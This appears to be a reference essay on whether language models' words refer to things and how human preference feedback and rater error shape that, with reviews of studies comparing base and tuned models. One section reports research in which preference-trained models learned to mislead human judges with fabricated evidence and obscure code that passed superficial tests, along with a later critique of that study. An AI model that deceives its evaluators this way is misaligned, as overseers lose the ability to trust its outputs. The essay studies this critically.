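The intuition that Swampman has thoughts is strong partly because he is so much like a person. *What really lives in the swamp* reports the objectors' case that he would see, plan and wonder how he came to be in a swamp. Nobody needs to suppose this about a language model, so much of the objection to historical theories does not apply to Swamp LLM. Some of it remains, however. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare Swamp LLM with ants whose trail happens to spell words, but the ants' luck produces only one sentence. After one enormous stroke of luck, Swamp LLM would answer questions about Canberra correctly for as long as anyone asked. Some readers will feel that such reliability is at least some evidence that its words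 refer.

*Teleosemantics & Swampman* summarises David Papineau's reply that a historical theory of content has to explain actual cases, so an imaginary case does not refute it, just as an imaginary liquid that behaves like water does not refute the theory that water is H₂O. This is a good answer to Swamp LLM. A model with seven billion 16-bit parameters has 112 billion bits, so tossing coins would produce any particular setting with probability one in 2 to the power of 112 billion. The answer helps less with A and B, because people copy models every day and could easily release a model that feedback had barely changed. The verdict on A and B therefore deserves more weight than the verdict on Swamp LLM.

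### Names that no earlier text used

In the previous example, where a model was misled about The Hague, the English meaning of "capital" determined what the model's sentence was about. An invented name has no such public meaning, so something else must connect it to the thing it names.

Lederman and Mahowald use invented names to test a view they call bibliotechnism, on which a language model passes on what people have written, as a library or photocopier does, and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. They first defend the view against the objection that models write new sentences. They argue that copying can explain more than the repetition of whole sentences. If a page of a biography blows into a faulty photocopier, "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet. If a simple program swaps names in sentences and turns "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564", the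 result is false but meaningful, because the program copied the name and kept the structure of the sentence. Modern models do something more elaborate, which depends on whether the text they learned from was intelligible.

Invented names are harder for the view to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, make up a new name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. They think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. In their other example, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and describes it using those names. They present this as something models could do, not an experiment they ran.

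Copying from the pretraining text can't supply the referent in either case. The words "Marion" and "Starlight" occur in the corpus, but by assumption nobody there used them together to name Robespierre. A chain of communication would lead back to other people called Marion. In the drawing case, there was nothing to name until the model drew it.

Lederman and Mahowald consider whether human feedback could supply the referent instead. They reject the idea because base models, which are trained without feedback, also produce text that seems meaningful. They conjecture that base models could invent names well enough for their output to have as strong a claim to refer as that of models trained with feedback. If so, whatever connects "Marion Starlight" to Robespierre is there before any rater sees an answer. They don't test the conjecture, but it is plausible, since many books contain pseudonyms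 and a base model could continue a document in which a writer had disguised a few historical figures.

The feedback explanation faces another difficulty even if base models turn out to be bad at the task. No rater had judged answers about Marion Starlight. At most, raters rewarded general habits, such as doing what a request asks and using a name consistently. Those habits could help explain how a model coins names, but not why this name refers to Robespierre rather than Saint-Just, who also sat on the Committee and died in the same reaction.

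The selection theory can explain this case better than copying can. If a state about Robespierre supplied the facts in GPT-4's story, the invented name could be about him because of that state, even though nobody had used the name before. Raters might have helped give the state its function earlier, by preferring true answers about Robespierre. In a base model, the function would have to come from pretraining, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue only tentatively that it can. Only a study of GPT-4's internal workings could show whether it used such a state in this conversation.

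Lederman and Mahowald also consider whether the new name could get its referent from the person who typed the request or from readers. That person may have intended the name to refer to whomever the story fitted, but Lederman and Mahowald think the model's answer would refer just as well if a program had produced the same request at random. If readers supplied the referent, it would be hard to exclude things that plainly have no linguistic meaning. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a frog that evolved to croak something like "rain" on nights before wet days. A listener could learn about the weather from the croak, but the frog would not have used the English word.

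Lederman and Mahowald suggest that models may have beliefs and intentions after all. According to interpretationism, a system has them if supposing so explains its behaviour accurately, in many circumstances and without much calculation. A model with intentions could name things as people do, without needing raters. Lederman and Mahowald treat invented names as some evidence for their suggestion, not as proof. They also have some sympathy with the view that such names don't refer. That view is easier to accept than it sounds, because a reader could take Marion Starlight for a fictional character based on Robespierre. The intuition that the name refers to Robespierre is weaker than the intuition that "Canberra" refers to a city.

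### A model taken to Mars

Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a model trained on Earth to Mars. The model stays the same, but its surroundings change. Gravity there is 0.38 of Earth's, so the settlers' sense of "heavy" and "light" begins to shift. "Outside" comes to mean a place where they would die, and dust storms replace rain in their talk about the weather. Their language changes because they live on Mars, but the model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until text by the settlers enters its training. He concludes that the model's states follow text about a world and not the world itself, and compares the model to "a map of Earth carried to Mars".

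But a map of Earth is still about Earth when it is on Mars. Using it to look for a Martian valley would be a mistake, which we could describe only because we know what the map represents. Likewise, the model's advice to "step outside for fresh air" is dangerous because "outside" refers to the place beyond the airlock. If the word referred to nothing, the advice would be useless but not wrong. Most of the examples show that the model has out-of-date expectations, as a new arrival from Earth would.

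Philosophers have discussed a related case in which someone unknowingly moves to Twin Earth. Many think the traveller's word "water" keeps referring to H₂O at first and comes to refer to XYZ only after a long time. So a speaker's words can refer even when they lag behind her surroundings. But living there eventually changes the traveller, whereas it would not change a model with fixed parameters, and that part of Cojocariu's contrast still holds.

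Even that part depends on how people use the model. The settlers would presumably tell it where they were, and a model that has read a great deal about Mars would probably then stop recommending a walk. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) gives some evidence about how readily models take up new uses in a conversation. It tested models that can process images by giving them a made-up name for something in a picture. The models used the new name most for unfamiliar objects and least for things with a familiar name. GPT-4o Mini, an older and smaller model, preferred the familiar name especially strongly. Settlers who gave an old word a new use might therefore have to insist on the new use when talking to the model.

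The settlers in Cojocariu's story give no feedback, but in a variant devised for this reference, they rate the model's answers. Suppose they have come to call falling dust "rain". Each request contains only numbers from their weather instruments and asks for a forecast, and the model offers two answers, "rain" and "dry". The settlers choose "rain" whenever dust is about to fall. They write nothing for the model to imitate, so any change in how it uses the word must come from their choices.

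Suppose the model initially outputs "rain" on 5 per cent of such days and "dry" on the rest. With the step sizes from the Canberra example, one choice would raise this to about 13 per cent, and ten choices in a row to about half. The model must already be able to recognise a dusty day from the numbers, since the choices carry too little information to teach it that. The choices connect this ability to a word that nobody in the corpus had used for dust.

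On the selection theory, the state that responds to dust would gain influence over the word "rain" because the settlers' choices favoured it, and it would acquire the function of tracking dust on Mars. The chain theory can support a similar conclusion. Koch allows that a name keeps its referent unless something gives it a different use, and if the same holds for "rain", the settlers' corrections would have given it one. Cojocariu would answer that only a judgement about text reached the model, and that its forecasts would go wrong again if the settlers stopped rating and the climate changed. That is true, but it shows that the model depends on the settlers to keep its words up to date, which the inheritance reply already allows for.

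Raters on Earth who saw the same numbers and the same two answers would choose "dry". If they trained one copy of the model and the settlers trained another, the copies would come to use "rain" differently. The corpus can't explain this difference, which comes from the raters' surroundings.

The raters' choices would still leave the new meaning of "rain" partly open. Water never falls on the settlement, so no comparison would show whether the word now covers dust alone or anything that falls from the sky. The verdict also applies only to a limited extent to ordinary chatbots, because raters usually share a planet and a language with the people who wrote the corpus. British raters might push a model towards using "boot" for part of a car, but British writers had already given the word that use. Raters' choices could give a word a new referent only where raters use it in a way that the corpus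 does not.

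## Studies of rater error, and whether error breaks the link

A rater who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia is making a mistake, but settlers on Mars who all call falling dust "rain" are not, because the word has come to mean that among them. Developers know that raters often choose badly, and several groups of researchers have measured how often. How such mistakes affect reference depends on the theory of reference and on whether raters make them separately or together.

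### How often raters agree

Developers rarely have an independent record of which answer was better, so they usually compare raters with one another. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. Contractors from the same suppliers who had neither produced training data nor taken a screening test agreed 77.3 per cent of the time, so screening did not obviously make raters agree more often.

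Earlier projects had similar results. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters who compared summaries agreed on 72 per cent of pairs. The researchers agreed with each other only slightly more often. They agreed on about 65 per cent of the hardest pairs and 80 per cent of the easiest, and reached about 95 per cent only when they discussed the pairs. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people had the harder task of picking the best of four texts. The researchers agreed with each other about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They agreed with the hired raters only 38 per cent of the time on one task and 46 per cent on another.

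More recent figures are not much higher. *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data automatically, reports that people agreed on nearly 80 per cent of 300 pairs.

These are all rates of agreement, and two raters who agree may both be wrong. To estimate accuracy from agreement, we have to assume something about how the errors arise.

### Errors that cancel out

Suppose that every pair contains one right answer, and that each rater picks the wrong one with probability e, whatever the other raters do. Two raters agree if both are right, which has probability (1 − e)², or if both are wrong, which has probability e². Their rate of agreement is therefore

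(1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

If raters agree 73 per cent of the time, their error rate e is about 16 per cent. A rater who chose correctly on two-thirds of the pairs and clicked at random on the rest would have about the same error rate.

A reward model trained on many such choices does best when it predicts that 84 per cent of raters will pick the right answer, which requires giving that answer a reward higher by ln((1 − e)/e), or about 1.65. If the penalty weight β is 1, this multiplies the odds of "Canberra" against "Sydney" by about five. A model that began by naming Canberra twice as often as Sydney would then name it about ten times as often. With faultless raters the difference in reward would keep growing, so errors do weaken the learned preference for the right answer. But the right answer keeps the higher reward as long as raters err less than half the time.

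The summary project provides a rough test of whether raters err independently. On pairs that several raters had judged, a single rater agreed with the researchers 72 per cent of the time, and the majority choice of three raters agreed with them 77 per cent of the time. If everyone, including the researchers, erred independently at a rate of 17 per cent, a majority of three would be wrong on about 8 per cent of pairs and would agree with a researcher on 78 per cent, which is close to the observed 77 per cent.

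Much of the disagreement does seem to be of the kind that cancels out when developers collect enough choices. The 72 per cent could also arise if everyone agreed about 44 per cent of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, but this explanation fits less well. The majority of three random choices is also random, so three raters would then have agreed with the researchers no more often than one did, and in fact they agreed more often. The test can't show that the answers on which raters and researchers converged were right.

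The calculation also assumes that each pair has one right answer. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) stresses that raters may disagree because a text is ambiguous or because they hold different values, and that several answers may be acceptable. If two raters disagree about which of two true paragraphs on Canberra is better written, the formula counts an error even though neither has made a mistake. According to Coyne, agreement makes sense as a check when raters are supposed to converge on an external standard, such as the facts, but not when they are supposed to represent the varied preferences of a population. Questions about capitals are clearly factual. In a dataset that mixes facts with matters of taste, 16 per cent is probably too high an estimate of factual error if raters err independently, but it may be far too low if they tend to make the same mistakes.

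### Errors that raters share

The formula gives the same rate of agreement for an error rate of e as for 1 − e, so raters who are wrong 84 per cent of the time agree as often as raters who are wrong 16 per cent of the time. A group of raters is unlikely to be wrong that often about everything, but many people share misconceptions about particular subjects.

Suppose that raters err 10 per cent of the time on nine-tenths of the questions, and that on the remaining tenth a popular misconception leads 70 per cent of them to the wrong answer. Two raters would then agree about 80 per cent of the time, more often than InstructGPT's raters did. But on the questions that attract the misconception, the reward gap is ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85. The reward model learns to score "Sydney" above "Canberra", and the language model that began by naming Canberra twice as often now names Sydney slightly more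 often. Hiring more raters and taking the majority answer makes this worse, because a majority of three is wrong on 78 per cent of these questions, compared with 70 per cent for a single rater.

Some common checks would miss the problem. Developers often test raters on examples that the developers labelled. This shows whether raters reproduce the developers' judgements, as Coyne observes, so a rater who shares a developer's misconception will pass. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* warns that it is "perilous" to have the same pool of raters train a model and then evaluate it, because a good result shows only that the model has learned what those raters like. Raters who look up facts on the same website, or ask the same AI tool, will also share its mistakes.

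One well-documented error that raters share concerns tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, instructing them to sound authoritative in some cases and cautious and unsure in others. Crowd workers, who were told to check claims on Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each text contained factual errors. The researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

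In texts that models wrote without any instruction about tone, the workers found factual errors in 4.3 per cent and the researchers in 20.3 per cent. In the authoritative texts, the workers found errors in 2.2 per cent and the researchers in 24.6 per cent. In the cautious texts, the figures were 7.1 and 12.5 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. By those labels, even if every text the workers marked did contain an error, they noticed errors in at most about a fifth of the ordinary texts that contained them and a tenth of the authoritative ones.

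Missed errors need not reverse the reward, since a rater who misses an error may still prefer the true answer for some other reason. Suppose she compares a confident-sounding false answer with a hesitant-sounding true one. If she notices the error, she picks the true answer. If she doesn't, she picks the false one with probability s. If she notices a tenth of such errors, she will choose wrongly more than half the time once s exceeds about 56 per cent, so a fairly mild preference for confident writing is enough to make the reward model prefer the false answer. If she notices a fifth, s has to exceed about 63 per cent.

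Raters seem to prefer assertive writing, although how strongly remains unclear. In Hosking and colleagues' data, people gave higher overall scores to texts that others had judged more assertive, with a correlation of 0.68. This may be because assertiveness raises scores or because people hear good answers as assertive. Overall scores also reflected truth only weakly, and a refusal to answer lowered them far more than a factual error did. The preferences that developers collect for training are usually overall judgements of this sort.

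In another part of the study, Hosking and colleagues showed workers some texts that answered a different request from the one on the page. The workers rightly marked these texts as irrelevant, but also tended to mark them as factually wrong, although a text's claims can be true even if it answers the wrong request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a first impression of a text and let it influence their other judgements. The models date from 2023, so the error rates are out of date. But the effect of tone comes from readers, so there is no obvious reason for it to fade as models improve.

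*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that inconsistent raters can also skew results in one direction. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is preference training that uses a reward model.) The researchers examined two sets of ratings. When they left out the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random slips would largely cancel out in an average, so the inconsistent raters must have been pushing the results one way.

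Those ratings concern harm, and a rater may have no settled view about whether a request is harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. They think raters are more dependable when one answer is clearly better than the other. They also point out that raters who are each very consistent may be measuring different things, for example if "helpful" means informative to one and emotionally supportive to another. A question about the capital of Australia leaves less room for either problem, but a rater who doesn't know the answer still has to choose a response.

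### Whether training makes mistakes harder to spot

Preference training rewards whatever raters approve of, so it might teach a model to produce errors that raters miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models. One chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and the other wrote computer programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups judged output from before and after preference training without knowing which was which.

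After training, people approved of the models' output 6 to 14 percentage points more often, depending on the setting, although the output was rarely more correct. People also became worse at judging it.

| Setting | Rater errors before training | Rater errors after training | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
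| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The two right-hand columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first setting, the raters' error rate exceeded 50 per cent, the point at which shared mistakes reverse a reward. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model backed its wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests people tried.

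Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these results and found faults that make them hard to apply to ordinary training. The software cut the stories so short that the model being trained could not have worked out the answer to about 87 per cent of the questions. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. Chandna and colleagues found that the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98 per cent of the time.

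Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, it learned little, though the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. They repeated only one of the three settings and did not rerun the study with human judges. Wen and colleagues had told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real raters often can't check a long document either. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates some incentive to mislead, but doubt that the original experiment shows how strong it is in practice.

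Their correction does not overturn the human result for those particular models, because the people who judged the answers had the stories. It also shows that training at first had no way to favour answers that fitted the story, because the reward model could not read it. Once the reward model could read the story, training favoured true answers. The two experiments used almost the same preference data but differed in whether the judgements that drove the training could depend on the facts.

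### False beliefs about the right thing

If reference passes along chains of communication, none of these errors need break the link. Kripke illustrated this with a story about Kurt Gödel, whom most people who have heard of him know only as the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In the story, a man named Schmidt did the work, and Gödel took the manuscript and published it as his own. If a name referred to whoever fits what speakers believe, people who say "Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" would be talking about Schmidt and telling the truth. Kripke thought it clear that they would be talking about Gödel and saying something false.

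Everyone in this story makes the same mistake, so the case covers shared bias as well as the odd misinformed individual. Kripke added a real example that involves Luke's mathematician. Many people know Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of the axioms of arithmetic that carry his name, but Richard Dedekind seems to have found them first. When those people say "Peano", they still mean Peano, not Dedekind. Similarly, the word "whale" referred to whales even when nearly everybody thought whales were fish.

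So if most raters reward "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, the model's false answer is still about Sydney. A reversed reward gap makes the model less accurate, but on this theory it doesn't change which city the model's word "Sydney" refers to.

Most raters are like Burge's patient rather than his doctors. If they reward a model for diagnosing arthritis in thighs, the model will make false claims about arthritis. Burge also argued that the patient would have had a different belief if doctors had used the word more broadly. This point could apply to raters where they are the authorities on a word. For instance, a developer might coin a label for requests that its model should refuse. No outside expert sets the standard for such a label. If raters all apply it more broadly than the developer intended, and the developer lets them, their usage may determine what it means.

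### When a mistake becomes the practice

Gareth Evans thought that Kripke's picture made reference too stable. His example was "Madagascar", which, in a slightly different form, originally named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood a report from sailors and applied the name to the island. He meant to use it as the sailors did, so on a simple version of the chain theory his word, and ours, should still refer to the mainland. Yet "Madagascar" now refers to the island. Kripke later accepted the example and suggested that the name's widespread present use for the island overrides its older connection.

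Evans explains the change by the dominant source of people's information. Before long, nearly everything they believed about "Madagascar" came from the island. Michael Devitt explains it differently. On his account, speakers ground a name, or tie it to its bearer, each time they use it for something in front of them, as well as when somebody first bestows it. Sailors and traders who followed Marco Polo used "Madagascar" for the island they were looking at, and in time these groundings far outnumbered the older ones on the mainland.

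Marco Polo applied a name to the wrong thing, whereas a rater who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia applies "Sydney" to the right city but believes something false about it. One comparison may not reveal which kind of mistake she has made. If she prefers "The capital of Australia is Sydney", she might believe that parliament sits in Sydney, or she might have the names "Sydney" and "Canberra" swapped. If she had swapped them, she would also prefer answers that put the Opera House in Canberra. Popular misconceptions about capitals don't produce that pattern, so they are unlikely to change what the names refer to.

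Even raters who did swap the names would have difficulty changing what they refer to. On Evans's account, the corpus would remain the dominant source for such familiar names. On Devitt's account, most comparisons don't ground a name, because the rater is looking at two sentences, not a city. A rater who chooses between captions while looking at a photograph comes closer to grounding one, and the Martian settlers come closer still.

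A rare name could shift more easily. Suppose that only a handful of documents mention a small village, and that raters confuse it with a larger one nearby, so they keep preferring answers that credit it with its neighbour's church, market and famous poet. Most of what the model associates with the name might then come from the neighbour, and on Evans's account the name in the model's answers would begin to refer to the neighbour. If people published those answers and others copied them, the misuse could become general, as Marco Polo's did. But several things would have to go wrong together, and the raters would have to make the same mistake throughout, because random errors would associate the name with no village in particular.

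### What a state is for when raters are wrong

On the selection theory, rater error matters because it affects which internal states gain influence. The toy language model described earlier has one state that favours the city where the government sits and another that favours the most famous city. If raters err independently 16 per cent of the time, the government state gains one unit from a comparison of Canberra with Sydney with probability 0.84 and loses one with probability 0.16, for an average gain of 0.68 units. After a hundred such comparisons, each with equal weight, it would be about 68 units ahead, a lead that chance would almost never erase. No other state could do better by predicting the raters' errors, because random errors have no pattern. Random error therefore slows selection, but selection still favours the truth.

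Shared mistakes do have a pattern. If most raters prefer Sydney to Canberra, Toronto to Ottawa and Paris to Lyon, the government state loses one unit overall and the fame state gains three. The fame state then determines the model's answers about capitals because it matched what the raters believed. Its function would therefore seem to be to track the raters' beliefs, or the fame of cities, and not which city is the capital.

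Selection theorists can reply that a norm can still apply to a system that fails to meet it. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that it can make sense for an animal's predator detector to raise many false alarms, because missing a single predator may be fatal. The detector can have the function of detecting predators even if its alarms are usually wrong. By the same reasoning, raters who aim at the truth and often miss it still set a standard of truth, and the model that answers "Sydney" fails to meet it. This is a good reply for any state that owes some of its influence to true answers. Raters who are wrong about Australia and Canada may be right about forty other countries, and a state that tracks seats of government could gain enough influence from those comparisons to keep its function, even if another state determines the answer about Australia.

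The reply doesn't work for a state that gained influence only by matching raters' mistakes. Animals still have the alarm because it was sometimes right, despite the false alarms. In the toy model, however, the raters' mistakes about Australia and Canada explain the fame state's success. The raters meant to reward the truth, but on the selected-effects theory a state's function depends on what their choices did, whatever they intended. On questions where most raters share a misconception, then, feedback can give a state the wrong function. The word "Sydney" may still refer to Sydney, but the state that leads the model to choose it would not be about capitals.

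Feedback also doesn't pass on reference just because raters usually pick the true answer. Suppose assertive answers were true more often than hesitant ones, and raters chose by tone alone. Raters would usually pick the true answer, but the states that gained influence would be those that make answers sound assertive. In Hosking and colleagues' sample, the assertive texts contained more errors than the cautious ones, so choosing by tone would not have favored true answers.

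A rater with no contact with her subject raises a similar problem. Contact can come through testimony, which Coyne lists with first-hand knowledge and expertise among the qualifications for judging a factual matter. If a rater looks up the melting point of uranium, the metal's actual melting point affects her choice through the people who measured it. A rater who cannot look it up and has no idea would choose the same answer whatever the melting point was. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the reward model that never received the stories likewise had no contact with what happened in them. On the selection theory, its scores could not give any state the function of tracking those events.

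Careless clicking is harmless if it is random, because a rater who always clicks at random is wrong half the time and creates no reward gap. But many careless raters have habits, such as picking the longer answer, and these create a shared bias that collecting more choices will not remove.

The table shows what each theory implies about these errors. The entry for the chain theory assumes that pretraining has already made the model a link in the chain.

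| Kind of error | Effect on the learned reward | Chain theory | Selection theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise: raters slip separately, less than half the time | The gap shrinks but still favours the right answer | Reference is unaffected | States that track the facts still gain influence, only more slowly |
| False belief among a minority of raters | Much the same as noise | Reference is unaffected, and those raters reward falsehoods about the right thing | Much the same as noise |
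| Shared bias: most raters prefer the same wrong answers | The gap reverses on those questions | The model says more false things about the right thing, and a name shifts only if raters misapply it and the misuse becomes the practice | States may acquire the function of tracking the raters' beliefs or tastes on those questions |
| No contact with the subject, even through testimony | The gap depends on tone, length and other features of the text | Reference is unaffected | These ratings give no state a function that concerns the subject |
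| Careless clicking | No gap if clicks are random, and a bias if they follow a habit | Reference is unaffected | Random clicks select nothing, and habitual ones favour states that suit the habit |

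## Experiments that compare models before and after feedback

Several companies have released both the base and tuned versions of the same model, so researchers can compare them to see what tuning changed. If feedback created or changed links between words and things, the tuned model should store facts differently or use names differently. If feedback only selects among links formed in pretraining, the two versions should share most of their internal structure and differ in how much each part influences the answers.

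Such comparisons can also test factual claims that the philosophical arguments rely on. Koch's argument extends to chatbots only if feedback leaves their use of names largely unchanged. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument depends on preferences for truth strengthening the states that carry facts.

### Where a model keeps a fact

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with tuned versions of them, mainly Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral 7B. They located facts by transplanting internal states from one input to another. For example, a model reads "The city of Seattle is in France" and has to label it true or false. The researchers then save its internal states as it reads "The city of Paris is in France". When the model reads the Seattle sentence again, they replace its state at one word and one layer of the network with the matching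 state from the Paris sentence. If the model now leans towards "true", that state carries information the model uses to judge the statement. Repeating this for every word and layer produces a map of where the model holds that information.

The maps for the base and tuned versions of Llama were nearly the same, with a correlation of at least 0.98 across seven sets of statements. The correlation slightly overstates the similarity because Du and colleagues set values in the weaker half of the scale to zero before comparing the maps, which hides small differences. At single locations, the maps still differed by up to half of the full scale.

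They also moved states from one model to the other. States from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but states from the tuned model often failed in the base model. So tuning added new ways of representing facts while the old ones remained usable. This result bears most directly on whether feedback moves links, because if tuning had changed what the state for Paris stands for, the tuned model should have misjudged where Paris is when given the base model's state.

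To find how each model represents truth, the researchers averaged its internal states for true statements and subtracted the average for false ones. States further along the resulting direction tend to belong to true statements. The base model's direction classified the tuned Llama's states for statements about cities as true or false with 95.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 94.7 per cent for the tuned model's own direction. Across six subjects, the two accuracies always differed by less than 4 points. Adding the base model's direction to the tuned model's states also flipped its true-or-false answers about as well as adding the tuned model's own.

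The base model's direction correctly sorted only 81.1 per cent of the base model's own states for cities. So after tuning, true and false statements about cities lay further apart along a direction that already existed. We would expect this if the selection theory is right and training gives existing states more influence. But the change was large for only one of the six subjects.

Tuning did change refusal. The base Llama refused 21 per cent of harmful requests and the tuned one 98 per cent. When Du and colleagues added the tuned model's own refusal direction to its states, it refused every harmless request. When they added the base model's direction instead, it refused 8 per cent. Tuning can therefore change a model's internal structure considerably, but it did not do so for facts or truth.

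The study can't show what raters contributed, because the fully tuned models had learned from written answers as well as from preferences, and Du and colleagues did not compare the same model immediately before and after preference training.

### What "you" refers to

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, looked for features that only a tuned model has. They trained a separate network to describe the internal states of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) with one shared list of features. Each feature has a separate strength in each model, so tuning may have added a feature that is strong in the chat model and absent from the base model. An earlier version of the method produced many false candidates because it could set a feature's strength in the base model to zero even when the base model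 used that feature. Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the training that caused this.

Most of the chat-only features they describe concern conversation. Some respond to harmful requests, and one responds when a user says something false. Another responds to questions about the model's own experiences, with an activation of 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?" About 40 per cent of the chat-only features respond mainly to the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

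"You" is a promising case for the view that training after the base stage can supply reference. Like "here" and "us", it has no fixed referent, and in the corpus it addresses countless different readers. Chat training gives it one regular addressee. "Canberra" named a city before any model existed, but "you" and "I" may get a settled use in a model only when developers set up the roles of user and assistant. Developers can do that without raters' comparisons, though, because written example conversations set up the same roles.

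The feature for users' false statements matters to deference because a model can resist bad corrections only if it can detect them. Minder and colleagues' method can't show whether tuning created this feature or made an existing one respond in new circumstances. It also misses part of what tuning did, since transferring everything the features captured into the base model closed only 59 per cent of the gap between its predictions and the tuned model's over full answers.

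### How many words tuning changes

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared the word choices of Llama 2 7B and its chat version. The chat model answered 1,000 requests. At each position in an answer, the researchers gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first 77.7 per cent of the time and in its top three 92.2 per cent of the time. Meta had trained the chat model on human preferences, so raters supplied part of the feedback. Two other pairs of base and tuned models gave similar results, but those tuned models had learned only from written answers.

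The tokens that changed most often were words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". In one answer, the base model would also have chosen the tokens for "Chihuahua" and for the dog's weight and length. *Nudging* (2024) repeated the comparison with other models, including Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, and reports that base and tuned models disagree more often where the base model is uncertain.

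Counting matching tokens can hide an important change. If tuning turned "The capital of Australia is Canberra" into "The capital of Australia is Sydney", five of the six words (83 per cent) would still match, but the sentence would have gone from true to false. The count also misses changes in probability that don't affect the ranking. In the earlier worked example, a rater's choice of Canberra would count as no change because Canberra already ranked first, while a choice of Sydney moved Sydney from second to first.

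Changes of that second sort are fairly common, with the chat model's choice being the base model's second or third at about 14.5 per cent of positions. The formulas for preference training suggest this result, since they multiply probabilities the model already has. The figures are therefore consistent with feedback selecting among uses of words that the model learned in pretraining. They do not show that those uses refer to anything, because a ranking of tokens concerns only text.

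Lin, Ravichander and colleagues also made base models behave like assistants without tuning, by putting three carefully written examples and some general instructions in the prompt. On their test, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or beat the tuned versions. The models date from 2023 and the result may not hold for later ones, but it shows that these base models could already produce much of an assistant's behaviour.

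### Training for accuracy without raters

The selection argument is most persuasive when raters judge answers for accuracy alone. Several groups have trained models on such preferences, but they usually used an automatic judge because people check facts slowly. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, cite an estimate that professional fact-checkers take about nine minutes to check one biography.

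Tian and colleagues collected ten model-written biographies of each of 296 well-known people. Software split each biography into claims, and a small model trained for fact-checking compared them with Wikipedia. In each pair of biographies of the same person, the one with the larger share of supported claims counted as preferred. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on these preferences with DPO and tested it on biographies of 59 other people. The share of its claims that were correct rose from 70.1 to 89.5 per cent. Correct claims per biography rose from 12.2 to 17.1 and false ones fell from 5.2 to 2.0, so the improvement didn't come just from making fewer claims. Human checkers found a similar rise, from 58 to 85 per cent, in a Llama 1 model with the same training.

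The preferences contained less than a kilobyte of information. A ranking of ten biographies carries at most 21.8 bits, so the 296 rankings carried at most about 6,450 bits, and none of them concerned the 59 people in the test. The model's correct statements about those people must therefore have come from pretraining. Training on the preferences led it to favour what it knew over guesses.

A second version of the experiment did not use Wikipedia. The researchers turned each claim into a question, had a language model answer it 20 times, and counted the claim as more reliable the more often the answers agreed. Training on preferences based on these estimates raised accuracy to 84.6 per cent, although no rater or reference text had provided information about the facts.

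On the selection theory, these two nearly equal results have different meanings. When Wikipedia supplied the standard, states gained influence because they made the model more likely to produce claims that matched what people had written about the world. In the second version, states gained influence because they made the model more likely to produce claims that a model would repeat consistently. Consistent answers are often true, but, as with assertive answers, that alone doesn't give any state the function of tracking facts. So the theory may assign different functions to two models that are about equally accurate.

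Training a model to prefer more accurate answers does not always make it more accurate. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 7B write biographies from memory and with retrieved documents. The biographies were 39.1 per cent accurate when written from memory and 55.4 per cent accurate when written with documents. But when the researchers trained the model to prefer the biographies written with documents, its accuracy fell to 23.5 per cent. Accuracy rose slightly, from 39.1 to 41.6 per cent, when both answers in each training pair came from the model's memory and a checker picked the more accurate one.

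Lin, Gao and colleagues think the first kind of training encouraged the model to write about things it did not know. The preferred biographies were more accurate, but they also contained details that the model could not have produced alone, and training seems to have favoured such details. Training a model to imitate the document-aided biographies also slightly lowered its accuracy. Knowledgeable raters may therefore fail to pass on their knowledge by writing answers. If a rater writes facts that are new to the model, the model may learn to sound informed without learning the facts.

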